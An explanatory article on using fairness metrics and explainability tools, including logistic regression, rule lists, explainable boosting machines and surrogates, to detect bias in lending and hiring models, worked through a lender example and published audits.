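# Using explainability tools to detect bias in deployed machine-learning models

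## What bias in a deployed model is, and what an explanation can add

Algorithmic bias is unequal treatment of people by a computer system that makes or informs decisions about them. *Algorithmic Bias* (Birhane, 2026) defines it broadly, to include discriminatory, unjust or inaccurate outcomes that vary with race, gender or another attribute of a person or group. In the older, statistical sense, an estimate is biased when its average misses the true value, as when a shop's delivery estimates are always a few hours too early. The textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2022) mostly avoids the social sense of the word because different disciplines understand it differently. The social sense is still the one that matters when a model screens job applicants, approves loans or picks people for checks.

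Explainability tools are methods for finding out why a model gave a particular output, and people often use them when they suspect bias. Their usefulness for this is less clear than their reputation suggests. *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 175 articles that credit explanations with some benefit to fairness, and found that many of the claims were vague or poorly matched to what the methods can do. Judging these claims requires some background on how a model reaches a decision.

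### From application to decision

A lender might use a model to predict whether an applicant will repay a loan. The lender has records of past borrowers, each containing some details from the application and a label, which is the recorded outcome the model learns to predict. In this case, the label is whether the borrower repaid. Training adjusts the model until its outputs fit the labels as closely as they can.

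The result is a function that turns an applicant's details into a score. *Classification*, a chapter of the same textbook, writes the ideal score as r(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x), the probability that someone with details x repays (Y = 1). This is the share of people with exactly those details who repay. No lender has enough records to calculate that share for every combination of details, so a real model approximates it.

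A lender turns scores into decisions by setting a threshold and approving everyone above it. The threshold depends on what mistakes cost. The chapter's credit example assumes that a bad loan loses six times what a good loan earns. If p is the probability of repayment, the expected gain from lending is p − 6(1 − p), which is positive only when p exceeds 6/7, or about 0.86. Applicants who score 0.85 and 0.87 are nearly the same risk, but only the second gets the loan.

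Deployment means using the trained model on new applicants. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) points out that these applicants may not resemble the people in the training records. Retraining means fitting the model again, usually on newer records, which partly reflect the model's earlier decisions. The lender learns whether a borrower repays only if it made the loan, so the records have no repayment label for an applicant it turned down.

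The lender in this example gives its model three inputs: income, years in the current job, and number of late payments. It also records each applicant's sex, but uses it only for audits, not in the model. Sex is a protected attribute, which means that the law restricts unequal treatment based on it or people consider such treatment wrong. Suppose an audit finds that the lender approves women less often than men.

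Although the model never receives anyone's sex, this probably happens through a proxy, an input that carries information about a protected attribute. Suppose more of the women applying to this lender have taken time out of work to look after children, and so have spent fewer years in their current job. The model marks down short job histories, which disadvantages women more. One such input is only weakly related to sex, but many inputs together can reveal it. *Classification* gives the example of visits to Pinterest, which at the time of writing had a small correlation with being female in the United States. A single visit reveals little, but a whole browsing history can identify gender fairly accurately. With enough inputs, a model can reconstruct a protected attribute that has been removed and compute much the same function as before.

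### Where the bias gets in

Proxies transmit a disparity through a model, but the disparity can have several sources. A lender that mistakes one source for another will probably apply the wrong fix.

The training records may contain too few people from one group. If most of this lender's past borrowers were men, the model has few examples from which to learn what a good application from a woman looks like. Suresh and Guttag note that even a perfectly representative sample may not fix this, because a group that makes up 5% of the population will make up only 5% of the sample, and the model may still be less reliable for that group.

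An input can also be less informative for one group than for another. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, studied a widely used US credit score using anonymised records on 50 million consumers. The score was 7 to 9 percent less accurate at predicting default for minority or low-income mortgage applicants, on a measure of how reliably it ranks good borrowers above bad ones. They tried training a separate model for each group and changing how much each group counted in training, but neither narrowed the gap much. Most of the gap came from the credit files, which for these applicants often covered few loans or few years. In their model of the mortgage market, making the scores equally precise would shrink the differences in approval rates by up to half. At the example lender, if a woman's household borrowed only in her husband's name, the lender learns almost nothing from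 her count of zero late payments.

Labels are a worse problem, because their faults pass straight into the predictions. Barocas and colleagues give the example of an employer whose model, trained on performance reviews, inherits any prejudices its managers have. Even repayment, which sounds more objective, depends on how someone defines it. In the US Federal Reserve data in *Classification*, a payment 90 days late on any account is one of the events that make a person a bad risk. If the example lender's staff quietly allow men an extra month before recording a default, men and women who behave identically will get different labels. An audit that uses those labels to identify the model's mistakes will have the same fault.

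Fairness also depends on how people use the score. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* discusses a tool that wrongly rates more Black prisoners than white ones as high risk. That looks unfair if a high rating keeps someone in prison, and much less so if it brings them extra services, though the scores are the same in both cases. At the example lender, loan officers might have discretion to approve people just under the threshold and use it more often for men. Explaining the model won't reveal that disparity, because the model plays no part in it.

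A disparity can appear without any of these faults. Women may score lower because their working lives have gone differently, even if the job histories are correct, the sample is large and the labels are sound. The encyclopedia entry treats accurate data about an unjust world as a separate category. Its example is a bank whose algorithm scores the average Black applicant lower because past discrimination left Black Americans with less wealth and income.

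Real cases tend to combine these. In *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged that the student loan company Earnest Operations had trained its models on arbitrary, discretionary human decisions. It also alleged that one model used the average default rate at an applicant's school or college, which penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones, and that Earnest had failed to test its models for this kind of effect. Earnest settled and agreed to stop using the default-rate input.

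### Measuring, explaining and judging

Detecting bias involves three different tasks: measuring a disparity, finding its cause, and judging whether it is unjust. Explanations help mainly with finding the cause.

A lender can measure bias in its model without an explanation tool. For each past borrower, it knows three yes-or-no facts: whether the person is a woman, whether the model would approve them, and whether they repaid. These facts combine in eight ways, and *Classification* shows that the proportions of borrowers with each combination are enough to check any of the standard statistical fairness criteria. But these proportions don't identify the cause of a gap in approvals. The same gap could come from a decision maker's spite or from an inequality that existed long before anyone applied for a loan.

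The weight a model puts on the protected attribute does not show whether it approves groups at equal rates, so those rates still have to be measured. Deck and colleagues found articles that treat a low weight as a guarantee of equal approval rates. But in the lender's model the weight on sex is zero, since sex is not an input, and women still get fewer loans. And where groups differ in how often they repay, a model may have to use the protected attribute to approve them at equal rates.

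Finding the cause of bias matters because the remedy depends on it. Suresh and Guttag imagine an engineer whose smile detector misses more women's smiles than men's. She collects more pictures of women, and the detector improves. Her colleague has a hiring model that rates women as less suitable, so he also collects more records of women. This doesn't help, because his labels are human ratings of candidates and the new ratings carry the same prejudice as the old ones.

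An explanation covers only how a model gets from its inputs to a score. It can show a lender that years in the current job accounts for most of the gap between men's and women's scores. It can't show why women have fewer years, or whether staff recorded defaults evenly, because those questions are about the world and the lender's own records. If the model learned from bad labels, even a perfectly accurate explanation will list ordinary-looking inputs and give no hint that anything is wrong. People have to follow up on the explanation by investigating where the data came from.

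Judging whether a disparity is objectionable is harder still. Barocas and colleagues suggest asking whether it is justified and whether it does harm. Their example is Amazon. A 2016 investigation found that in many US cities white residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live where the company offered free same-day delivery. Amazon replied that it had based its decisions on cost and efficiency and that race was not an explicit factor. That may well be true, but it does little to settle whether the disparity was objectionable. Hardly anyone would have minded if the system had favoured ZIP codes ending in an odd digit. The racial pattern was objectionable because of the history of segregation, and even a detailed explanation of the delivery model would not have included that history.

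The definition of "proxy" is also disputed, and an explanation tool gives the same output whichever definition is right. On one account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an input is a proxy only if it predicts the outcome solely because it correlates with the protected attribute. Years in a job would then probably not count as a proxy for gender, since a steady job plausibly helps anyone repay a loan. On another account, it depends on whether past injustice explains the correlation, so we would need to know why women's careers are shorter.

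The law is no more settled, at least in the United States. Much of the argument there concerns disparate impact, meaning a rule that looks neutral but falls harder on one group, whatever anyone intended. On 22 April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a rule stating that the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise liability for disparate impact (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). The rule's effective date is 21 July, according to a report to Congress by the government's audit office (GAO, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, 2026). The National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development association have since challenged the rule in federal court (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026). New Jersey, by contrast, has its own disparate-impact rules, which took effect in late 2025 and which a mortgage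 industry group has sued to halt (Lee, *MBA files lawsuit to halt New Jersey's disparate-impact rules*, 2026). A lender that traces a gap between groups to a particular input could therefore face different legal consequences depending on the state and the date.

Explanations can still be useful to a judge or a regulator because they can identify a specific factor in a model's decisions, such as years in the current job. It is much easier to argue about whether a lender needs to count that factor than about whether its model is fair in general.

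### Kinds of explanation

Some models need no separate explanation because people can read them directly, such as a scorecard that adds points for income and subtracts points for each late payment. Fragkathoulas, Papanikou and colleagues (2024), in *On Explaining Unfairness*, call such models intrinsically interpretable and warn that they may lose accuracy when the patterns in the data are complicated.

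Other models can be given post hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after training. Many of these methods treat the model as a black box. They feed in applications, sometimes altered ones, and record how the score changes. An outside auditor can do that without seeing the model's code. Other methods need access to the model's internals, which usually requires the owner's cooperation. A post hoc explanation is approximate or partial, so unlike a scorecard, it can misdescribe the model.

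Explanations also differ in how much they cover. A local explanation covers one decision. It might show a rejected loan applicant that her short job history lowered her score the most, or that two more years of employment would have got her the loan. A global explanation describes the model as a whole, for instance by ranking the inputs by their average influence on the score.

An auditor needs to know how much each input contributes to the difference in outcomes between groups. Explaining one woman's rejection doesn't show how the lender treats women in general. A global ranking of inputs can also mislead, because late payments might be the most influential input in the model and yet add nothing to the gap if men and women pay late equally often. Attribution methods, of which SHAP is the best known, assign each input a number for its contribution to the model's output, and with some adaptation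 they can measure its contribution to the gap. They are easiest to interpret on models with a manageable set of named inputs. Researchers also apply them to large language models, treating each word or piece of a word as an input, but there the numbers are harder to interpret.

### The order of work

Deck and colleagues describe a sequence in the research of detecting unfairness, analysing its sources and then mitigating it. The sequence needs a few more steps for a model in daily use, and the order of the steps matters.

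The lender first compares approvals and errors for women and men, which requires data on applicants' sex, the attribute it withheld from the model. If it finds a gap, it uses an explanation to trace the gap to particular inputs. It checks that explanation before acting, because Deck and colleagues cite several demonstrations that post hoc methods can make unfair models look fair. The lender keeps monitoring the model while it is in use, since next year's applicants may differ from this year's and the results may not stay fair.

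When the lender retrains the model, the change has to fit the cause. Adding records of women will help if the old sample had too few, but it won't correct bad labels. Simply dropping years in the current job may not work, because training can shift the weight onto income, which may also differ between men and women. The lender therefore repeats its measurements on the retrained model before using it to decide any applicant's loan.

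## Measuring disparities between groups

To compare how its model treats men and women, the lender needs people whose repayment it already knows. That rules out applicants it turned down. Suppose it takes 1,000 men and 1,000 women from its past borrowers and runs the model on all of them, with these results:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| People in the sample | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Repaid | 600 | 400 |
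| Repaid, and the model approves | 450 | 300 |
| Defaulted, and the model approves | 50 | 50 |
| All approvals | 500 | 350 |

Every measure in common use is some ratio of these counts.

### Rates and criteria

The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the favourable decision. For group g, it is P(Ŷ = 1 | A = g), where Ŷ = 1 means that the model approves someone and A is the protected attribute. This model's selection rate is 0.50 for men and 0.35 for women. The impact ratio divides a group's selection rate by the highest group selection rate, so the ratio for women is 0.35/0.50 = 0.70. Demographic parity requires equal selection rates, so this model fails it.

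Demographic parity does not depend on who repays, so the lender could satisfy it by approving the most reliable half of the men and a random half of the women. *Shapley meets Rawls* (Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard, 2026) raises a related objection, that demographic parity can give the same expected outcome to groups with different qualifications. A weaker version, conditional statistical parity, compares selection rates only among people who are alike on some legitimate factor, such as income.

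Other criteria use the label Y, which is 1 for people who repaid. The true positive rate, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = g), is the share of those people in group g whom the model approves. It is 450/600 for men and 300/400 for women, or 0.75 for both. Equal opportunity requires only that these rates match, so the model satisfies it.

Equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates. The false positive rate, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = g), is the share of defaulters that the model approves. It is 50/400 = 0.125 for men and 50/600 = 0.083 for women. The model fails equalized odds because a man who will default is more likely to get a loan than a woman who will default.

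Predictive parity requires precision, the share of approved people who repay, to be equal across groups. Precision, P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = g), is 450/500 = 0.90 for men and 300/350 ≈ 0.857 for women, so the model also fails this criterion.

That small gap in precision affects the lender's profit. At the costs assumed earlier, where a bad loan loses six times what a good one earns, the approved men bring in 450 − 6 × 50 = 150 units of profit, while the approved women bring in 300 − 6 × 50 = 0. The lender therefore has a commercial reason to approve fewer women, which would lower the impact ratio from its current 0.70.

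An auditor could truthfully report that this model treats women fairly, judged by equal opportunity, or unfairly, judged by demographic parity. It is usually impossible to build a model that meets all the criteria.

### Why the criteria conflict

A group's false positive rate (FPR) depends on its base rate, true positive rate (TPR) and precision, also called positive predictive value (PPV). In a group of N people, the base rate p is the share who repay.

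The group contains pN good borrowers, and the model approves TPR × pN of them. For each correct approval there are (1 − PPV)/PPV mistaken ones. At a precision of 0.90, for example, there is one mistake for every nine correct approvals. Multiplying these gives the number of mistaken approvals, and dividing by the (1 − p)N people who default gives the false positive rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

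For men this is 1.5 × 0.111 × 0.75 = 0.125, and for women 0.667 × 0.167 × 0.75 = 0.083, as before.

If two groups have the same precision and true positive rate, the last two factors are equal, so the false positive rates can be equal only if p is too. The exceptions are a model that makes no mistakes and degenerate cases, such as a model that approves nobody. If the lender raised women's precision to 0.90 and kept their true positive rate at 0.75, their false positive rate would fall to 0.056, less than half the men's. If it instead raised women's false positive rate to 0.125 to match the men's, it would approve 75 women who default, and women's precision would drop to 0.80.

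Even a perfect model would fail demographic parity here. It would approve the 600 men and 400 women who repay, for an impact ratio of 0.67, lower than the current model's. Making a model more accurate can therefore widen the gap in approvals. If the lender approved 500 women, at least 100 of them would default, since only 400 repay.

Amri-Jouidel and colleagues credit these impossibility results to Kleinberg and colleagues in 2016 and Chouldechova in 2017, and conclude that choosing a criterion is a question of ethical values. That seems right, though the size of the conflict varies a lot. If two groups have base rates of 0.50 and 0.48, and a model has the same precision and true positive rate for both, the second group's false positive rate would be only about 8% lower than the first's, a difference few people would object to.

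If the lender's staff record defaults unevenly across groups, the base rates will be wrong, and so will every measure that uses the labels. Demographic parity doesn't use the labels, which is one reason to calculate it even when nobody thinks approval rates should be equal.

### The four-fifths rule

The best-known threshold for the impact ratio comes from US employment law. Under federal guidelines from 1978, enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, meaning a substantially lower selection rate for one race, sex or ethnic group (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). Under this rule, the lender would have to approve at least 400 of the 1,000 women. The guidelines cover hiring, not loans, but auditors in other fields often use the same threshold.

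A ratio below 0.8 invites scrutiny but doesn't make a practice illegal, and an employer can then argue that its screening is justified. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the question under the Civil Rights Act is whether a screening device measures what the job requires.

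In December 2026 the EEOC, which enforces federal employment discrimination law, voted to rescind the Uniform Guidelines' selection standards, including the four-fifths rule, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*. It also voted to stop requiring large companies to report their workers' race and sex, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). Employers can still be liable for disparate impact under the Civil Rights Act, but under the CFPB's April rule, the credit statute does not allow such claims against lenders.

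The four-fifths rule compares approval rates, so it can miss a large difference in rejection rates. If a lender approves 99% of men and 96% of women, the impact ratio is 0.97, yet the lender rejects women four times as often. When selection rates are very low, the ratio can make a small difference look large. Rates of 2% and 1.5% give a ratio of 0.75, although the difference affects one person in 200. It helps to report the two selection rates along with their ratio.

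### Telling a gap from chance

A model that treats two groups identically will still rarely select exactly the same share of each, because any sample contains some luck. The usual check is a two-proportion z-test. It starts by assuming that both groups have the same underlying selection rate and estimates that rate by pooling them. If s₁ and s₂ are the selection rates and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of people, the pooled rate is

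p̂ = (s₁n₁ + s₂n₂)/(n₁ + n₂)

and the test statistic is

z = (s₁ − s₂)/√[p̂(1 − p̂)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

The denominator is the typical size of a gap from chance alone, so z is the observed gap as a multiple of that size. By convention, a gap is statistically significant if z is at least 1.96 in either direction, because chance alone would produce a z that large only about 5% of the time.

For the lender, p̂ = 850/2,000 = 0.425. With 1,000 people in each group, the denominator is 0.022 and z = 0.15/0.022, or about 6.8, so luck is not a plausible explanation for the gap. If a small branch has the same rates with 40 people per group, the model approves 20 men and 14 women. The impact ratio is still 0.70, but the denominator is 0.111 and z is about 1.4, which is not significant. At these rates, the gap becomes significant at about 84 people per group.

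The branch's result doesn't show that the model is fair. The branch may be using the same model with the same fault, and 80 people are too few to tell. An organisation that treats "not significant" as "fair" will almost automatically conclude that the model treats its smallest groups fairly, and these are often the groups for which the model has the least training data.

In very large samples, even small disparities can be statistically significant. With 20,000 people per group, selection rates of 50% and 49% differ significantly, though the impact ratio is 0.98. Auditors who follow the EEOC's approach therefore require both a ratio below 0.8 and a significant difference before they report adverse impact.

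### Four million job applications

A vendor can pass this test on its pooled data and still fail it on many individual jobs. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, showed this with records from pymetrics, a company whose models screen job applicants for employers. The data covered 4,197,168 applications from about 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

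Applicants to these positions play online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff in the role from random people in pymetrics' database. The model scores each applicant between 0 and 1, and pymetrics recommends those who score above 0.5. Bommasani and colleagues count applicants who are not recommended as rejected, because a position drew 2,404 applications on average and recruiters were unlikely to have read them all.

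In aggregate, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. No group's impact ratio was below 0.8, which agreed with an earlier analysis by pymetrics researchers. But the federal guidelines apply to each job separately. Bommasani and colleagues support this approach, pointing out that if a vendor recommended only men as doctors and only women as nurses, the overall recommendation rates for men and women could still be equal.

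They therefore tested each position separately, which raised the risk of false alarms. If a lender tests 100 branches that all treat men and women identically, about five will show a significant gap by luck at the usual 0.05 threshold. To limit this, the researchers used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. Each test gives a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if there is no real difference, and the correction ranks these from smallest to largest. With m tests, it finds the largest rank k whose p-value is at most 0.05 × k/m and counts only the first k results as significant. With 772 tests, the threshold at rank 100 is about 0.0065. On average, at most about 5% of the results counted as significant should be false alarms.

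| Group | Aggregate impact ratio | Positions tested | Adverse impact, uncorrected | Adverse impact, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.839 | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.62%) |
| Asian | 0.870 | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.32%) |
| Hispanic | 0.916 | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.80%) |
| White | 0.962 | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.46%) |

The aggregate ratios in the table are averages over positions, so they differ from the ratios of the overall selection rates. For Black applicants, the table gives 0.839, while dividing the overall rates (52.5 by 58.3) gives 0.90.

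The 82 positions with adverse impact on Black applicants made up 10.62% of positions but received 25.87% of all applications from Black applicants, probably in part because a gap is easier to confirm in a position with many applicants. If the models had recommended Black applicants to those positions at the rate of the most selected group, another 11,513 of their applications would have succeeded. The equivalent number for Asian applicants is 29,320. Sex made much less difference, with 17 positions showing adverse impact on women and one on men.

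Whether to apply the correction is also a judgement call. Bommasani and colleagues note that the uncorrected results may matter just as much for enforcement, because the EEOC could investigate particular employers. Someone deciding whether to investigate one position would want to know about all 136.

Missing data is a bigger limitation. About 60% of applicants did not report their race, and the researchers did not try to guess it. Following EEOC guidance, they also left out positions with fewer than 30 applicants who reported race. They reasonably expect to underestimate the number of people affected, because some affected applicants and positions are not counted. The percentages are less certain, and could be too high or too low if people who withhold their race tend to score differently from those who report it.

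The results also don't establish that anyone broke the law. The researchers had no independent measure of how good the applicants were or how well the models predicted job performance, and they could not tell whether a less discriminatory model would have served the same employers. The results do show that an aggregate figure is weak evidence of fairness, even when the vendor tries to remove bias from each model it builds. This matters in New York City because Local Law 144 requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools, and the city's guidance appears to let auditors merge a vendor's data from several employers before calculating the ratios.

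The same records also show a harm that group comparisons miss, which is that some applicants are rejected for every position they apply to. Of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, 4%, or about 20 people, were not recommended for any of them. That is a small number, but at every number of applications the researchers examined, more people were rejected everywhere than would be expected if the decisions were independent. One likely reason is that pymetrics keeps an applicant's game results for 330 days and reuses them, so someone who does badly with one model may also do badly with similar ones. For comparison, the researchers analysed an earlier experiment in which 83,000 invented applications went to 108 large US companies, and there the rate of rejection everywhere was about what independent decisions would produce.

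For the study, pymetrics also ran 939 of its applicants through 495 models. Every applicant was recommended by at least 52 of them. But in a simulation where people applied to a plausible range of jobs, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected from all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. An impact ratio can be exactly 1 even if the same few people in every group are rejected every time.

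### Following candidates through a hiring process

Most hiring takes several steps, and small disparities multiply. If women pass each of three stages at 90% of the men's rate, every stage satisfies the four-fifths rule, but the overall impact ratio is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.73.

Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, audited a process of this kind at Barcelona Activa, a public employment agency. The author works for Eticas, a company that carries out such audits. When an employer sends the agency a vacancy, an analyst turns it into search terms, searches for candidates on the commercial platform TalentClue, reviews the profiles it returns and draws up a shortlist. The audit divides the process into seven stages, including the employer's final choice. The data contained about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairs from September 2017 to September 2022.

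Overall, the process looked even. Women were 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. The shortlists looked different once Galdón-Clavell divided them by type of job. These are the shares of candidates who reached a shortlist:

| Type of job | Women | Men | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
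| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |

For jobs below €15,000 the ratio was 1.010, so the disadvantage was concentrated in better-paid and full-time work. Among people aged 46 to 55, the agency shortlisted 13.3% of men and 10.4% of women, but the rates were much closer among those aged 16 to 25.

Some groups were too small for firm conclusions. Of the 285 entries for non-binary candidates, about ten (3.51%) led to a shortlist, compared with 11.89% for men. The z-test is unreliable with so few cases, so Galdón-Clavell used Fisher's exact test. This test holds fixed the number of candidates in each group and the total number shortlisted, then calculates exactly how often chance would produce a split at least as uneven. The probability was less than one in a thousand, so the disparity is unlikely to be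 luck, but its size remains uncertain.

The data included no one aged 55 or over, although this group made up 15.6% of the city's workforce. Impact ratios cannot reveal this, because a group with no candidates has no selection rate. Galdón-Clavell discovered it by comparing the agency's candidates with official labour statistics, but could not tell whether older people never registered, whether searches or job requirements excluded them, or whether someone had removed their records.

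Galdón-Clavell argues that an audit of overall outcomes would have missed these disparities. The argument is persuasive, but it compares an even result in hiring with uneven results in shortlisting. The hiring figures are also less reliable, because the agency does not systematically record what employers do with its shortlists. One person can appear in many pairings, so the 497,000 entries provide less independent evidence than their number suggests.

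The audit also does not establish what caused the disparities, which might come from the candidates who registered, the platform, the analysts or some combination. TalentClue allows searches by sex and age, but nobody recorded which filters the analysts used, and the company did not disclose how it ranks candidates. The data did not include qualifications or experience, and 24% of records lacked gender. The gap between men and women in shortlisting also changed over time, from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to less than 1.3 in 2022.

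### What the software calculates

Fairlearn, which began at Microsoft, and AI Fairness 360, which IBM released in 2018, are free Python libraries that do most of this arithmetic. A user supplies the labels, the model's decisions and each person's group. For measurement, the libraries mainly compute the rates above and combine them into a single number, though the way they combine them can differ. Both also include methods for reducing disparities.

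Fairlearn can calculate almost any measure separately for each group, then report the largest difference or the smallest ratio between groups. The lender's demographic parity ratio is 0.70. Fairlearn's equalized odds difference is, by default, the larger of the gaps in true positive rate and false positive rate. For the lender, those gaps are 0 and 0.042, so the difference is 0.042.

In AI Fairness 360, the user names a privileged and an unprivileged group, and the toolkit compares the two. With men as the privileged group, its "disparate impact" is also 0.70. Its average odds difference, however, is the mean of the two gaps with their signs kept, which is −0.021. Gaps with opposite signs can therefore cancel out and hide a problem. If a model's true positive rate is 0.10 lower for women and its false positive rate is 0.10 higher, it makes more mistakes of both kinds about them, but the average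 odds difference is zero, while Fairlearn's measure is 0.10.

Fairlearn's approach has a drawback when there are many groups, because the smallest ratio often comes from the smallest group. If a lender's records include three people of some nationality and the model rejects all three, the demographic parity ratio is zero, however evenly the model treats everyone else. Fairlearn can list the number of people in each group beside the rates and resample the data to estimate how uncertain each figure is, but only if the user requests it.

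## Models that can be read directly

The measurements so far show that the example lender approves women less often than men, but not why. If its model is simple enough to read, the lender can look for the reason in the model itself.

### Weights and rules

Logistic regression is the simplest readable model in wide use. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. The total is in log-odds. If p is the probability of repayment, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Suppose training gives the lender this model, with income in thousands of dollars:

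log-odds = 0.4 + 0.02 × income + 0.15 × years in current job − 0.9 × late payments

The lender approves people whose probability of repaying exceeds 6/7, which means odds above 6 and log-odds above 1.79. A woman who earns $45,000, has spent five years in her job and has never paid late scores 0.4 + 0.9 + 0.75 = 2.05, so she gets the loan. With three years in the job she would score 1.75, and the lender would turn her down.

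An auditor can use the same weights to divide the gap between men's and women's average scores. If men average seven years in their jobs and women five, job history lowers women's average score by 0.15 × 2 = 0.30. If men earn $4,000 more on average, income lowers it by another 0.08. If both groups pay late equally often, late payments add nothing. The gap in average log-odds is therefore 0.38, and job history accounts for about four-fifths of it. The gap in approvals is harder to divide because it also depends on how many people score close to the threshold.

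Log-odds are easy to misread. *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice and Bob, whose risks of a bad outcome are 10% and 25%. Both are told that raising a certain input by one unit adds 1.61 to their log-odds, which multiplies their odds by five. The increase would raise Alice's risk to about 36% and Bob's to 62.5%, which would make him "high-risk". Few people could see these different effects from the weight. In a study with 36 participants, even skilled people could not reliably work out what small logistic models would predict. Dervovic and colleagues suggest replacing the curved conversion from log-odds to probability with a straight line, so that the same weight adds 31 percentage points to anyone's risk, up to 100%. On public credit data, this made the models only slightly worse at separating good risks from bad.

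A rule list avoids arithmetic altogether. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives one that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years of release from jail:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
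4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

An algorithm called CORELS learned this rule list from data, though it looks like a rule of thumb. CORELS searches for the list with the lowest sum of error rate and a penalty for each rule. If the penalty is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only when doing so reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point.

An auditor can see immediately that this list uses sex. It predicts an arrest for a 19-year-old man with no record and none for a woman of the same age with no record. The rules about prior offences need more investigation. If police arrest Black people more often for the same behaviour, a count of offences is partly a proxy for race, and an auditor could not tell that from the list alone.

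### The explainable boosting machine

In the lender's logistic regression, the tenth year in a job adds as much to the score as the first. A generalized additive model (GAM) drops this assumption by giving each input its own curve:

log-odds = β₀ + f₁(income) + f₂(years in current job) + f₃(late payments)

The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a GAM that learns its curves from many small decision trees. *InterpretML* (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019) introduced a free Python library from Microsoft that includes the EBM. Training starts by giving every applicant the same score. The algorithm then fits a small tree to one input, say income. The tree splits applicants into income bands and estimates how far the current predictions are off in each band. The algorithm adds a small fraction of that correction, such as 1%, to the income curve. Next it fits a tree for years in the job to the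 remaining errors, then one for late payments, and then returns to income.

This cycle repeats up to thousands of times. Each step is so small that the order of the inputs hardly matters. The algorithm also repeats the process on different samples of the data and averages the results, which makes the curves steadier. The trees for each input add up to a single stepped curve, which works as a lookup table. To score an applicant, the model looks up one number for each input and adds them. These numbers are the inputs' exact contributions, so they don't have to be estimated with a separate method such as SHAP. An EBM can also include terms for pairs of inputs, for example if a late payment matters more at a low income.

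The curves can expose a proxy. Suppose the lender adds a fourth input, the length of an applicant's longest career break. The curve is flat up to six months, drops sharply between six months and a year, and recovers for longer breaks. The auditor sees no obvious reason why a nine-month break would be a worse sign than a two-year one. But nine months is a plausible length for maternity leave, so the auditor checks who is in that range and finds that nearly all are women. A logistic regression would have fitted a straight line through the dip and hidden it. The auditor should also check how many past borrowers had such breaks, because a few defaults could produce the dip by chance.

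A sudden jump often comes from the way an organisation records its data. Suppose applicants with an income of zero score higher than those who earn $20,000. Staff may be entering zero when they skip the income check for existing customers, who tend to repay. If most existing customers are men, this shortcut gives men an advantage that has nothing to do with income.

The curves describe the model exactly, but they describe the borrowers less reliably. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) notes that GAMs with similar accuracy can have visibly different curves, and *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) gives examples where different ways of fitting them led to different insights. If career breaks and short job histories tend to go together, one model might penalise the breaks and another the short histories, and both might predict repayment equally well. The terms for pairs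 of inputs need particular care. *Cross Feature Selection to Eliminate Spurious Interactions and Single Feature Dominance* (Shree Charran R, 2023) warns that EBMs can pick up spurious interactions between redundant inputs, and that a single input can dominate all the pairs.

### Readable copies of opaque models

Many organisations use models that nobody can read, or buy scores from a vendor that keeps its model secret. In either case, an auditor can fit a surrogate, which is a readable model trained to predict the opaque model's outputs instead of the real outcomes. In the lender's case, the auditor would run past applications through the opaque model, record the scores and fit an EBM to them. The EBM's curves would then approximately describe the opaque model.

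A surrogate can reproduce a model's scores and still be wrong about how the model produces them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores. Race had an effect in that model after accounting for age and criminal history, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS appears to be nonlinear and may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. If the effect of age on the score is curved and the surrogate can only fit a straight line, the surrogate's weight on race may partly reflect that mismatch.

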